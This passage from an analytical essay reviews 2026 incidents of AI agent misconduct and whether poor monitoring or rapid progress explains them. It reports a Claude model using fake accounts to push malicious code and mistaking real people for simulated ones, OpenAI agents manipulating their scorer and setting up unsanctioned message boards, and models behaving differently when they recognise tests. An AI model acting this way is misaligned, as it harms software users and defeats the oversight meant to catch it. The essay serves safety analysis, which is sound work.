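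A similar ambiguity arose after the AISI incident. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's recreated exercise, but they more often wrote that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. Testers can compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so testers have less of it to read.

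In its reasoning, Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones. A model can therefore do real harm while treating the situation as only a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

### Foreseen in kind

One could argue that none of this was a surprise. A 2018 literature review by Everitt and colleagues already covered work on agents that interfere with their own reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The OpenAI agents' attempts to manipulate their scorer fit that description closely. AISI calls what it saw a kind of "goal-directed deception that, until recently, had been largely theoretical".

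The Decoder reports that by July 2026 METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agent misconduct across all the major AI companies. A reader of that work could have predicted that some agent, given a hard enough task, would probably cheat in a way its developers had not approved, but not which agents would do so, what their target would be, or in which week.

That is often all the foresight people need. A bank can't predict which cashier will steal or how, but it knows that some will, so it counts the money in every till. Likewise, nobody needed to predict an attack on a particular software project to watch the agents while they had internet access.

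But a forecast of this kind gives no date or probability, so it's hard to prove wrong and easy to put off acting on. AISI had weighed the risk of internet access for earlier models and judged it acceptable. It misjudged how likely the behaviour had become, and descriptions of possible misconduct written years earlier could not have supplied that probability.

### Speed or poor testing

Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had different causes, but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) reports that some people in the industry also see the incidents as failures by the companies rather than signs that AI is escaping human control.

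The dates mostly support them. One of Anthropic's four cases took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, after the events at both OpenAI and AISI. The warning was in its records for about seven months, and slower progress would not have helped unless someone read them. At OpenAI, two months passed between the first unsanctioned message boards and the attack.

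Speed also made matters worse indirectly. AISI admits that it did not revisit its judgement about internet access quickly enough as models became more capable. A decision that might once have stayed sound for years needed review within months. Anthropic also had little time when it prepared an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for wider use by its own staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the company introduced a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before that step. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use, and some of it came from long runs, which are difficult to test in a day.

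Greater capability alone does not seem to make models misbehave more. In one set of cybersecurity tests, UK AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not try more often. It concludes that the details of training matter a great deal, and these can change with every release.

Poor testing better explains the surprises of July 2026, because ordinary monitoring would probably have revealed both kinds of behaviour early at the pace AI was then improving. It is a weaker explanation of what happened with Mythos Preview, because people did look, but a day was not long enough.
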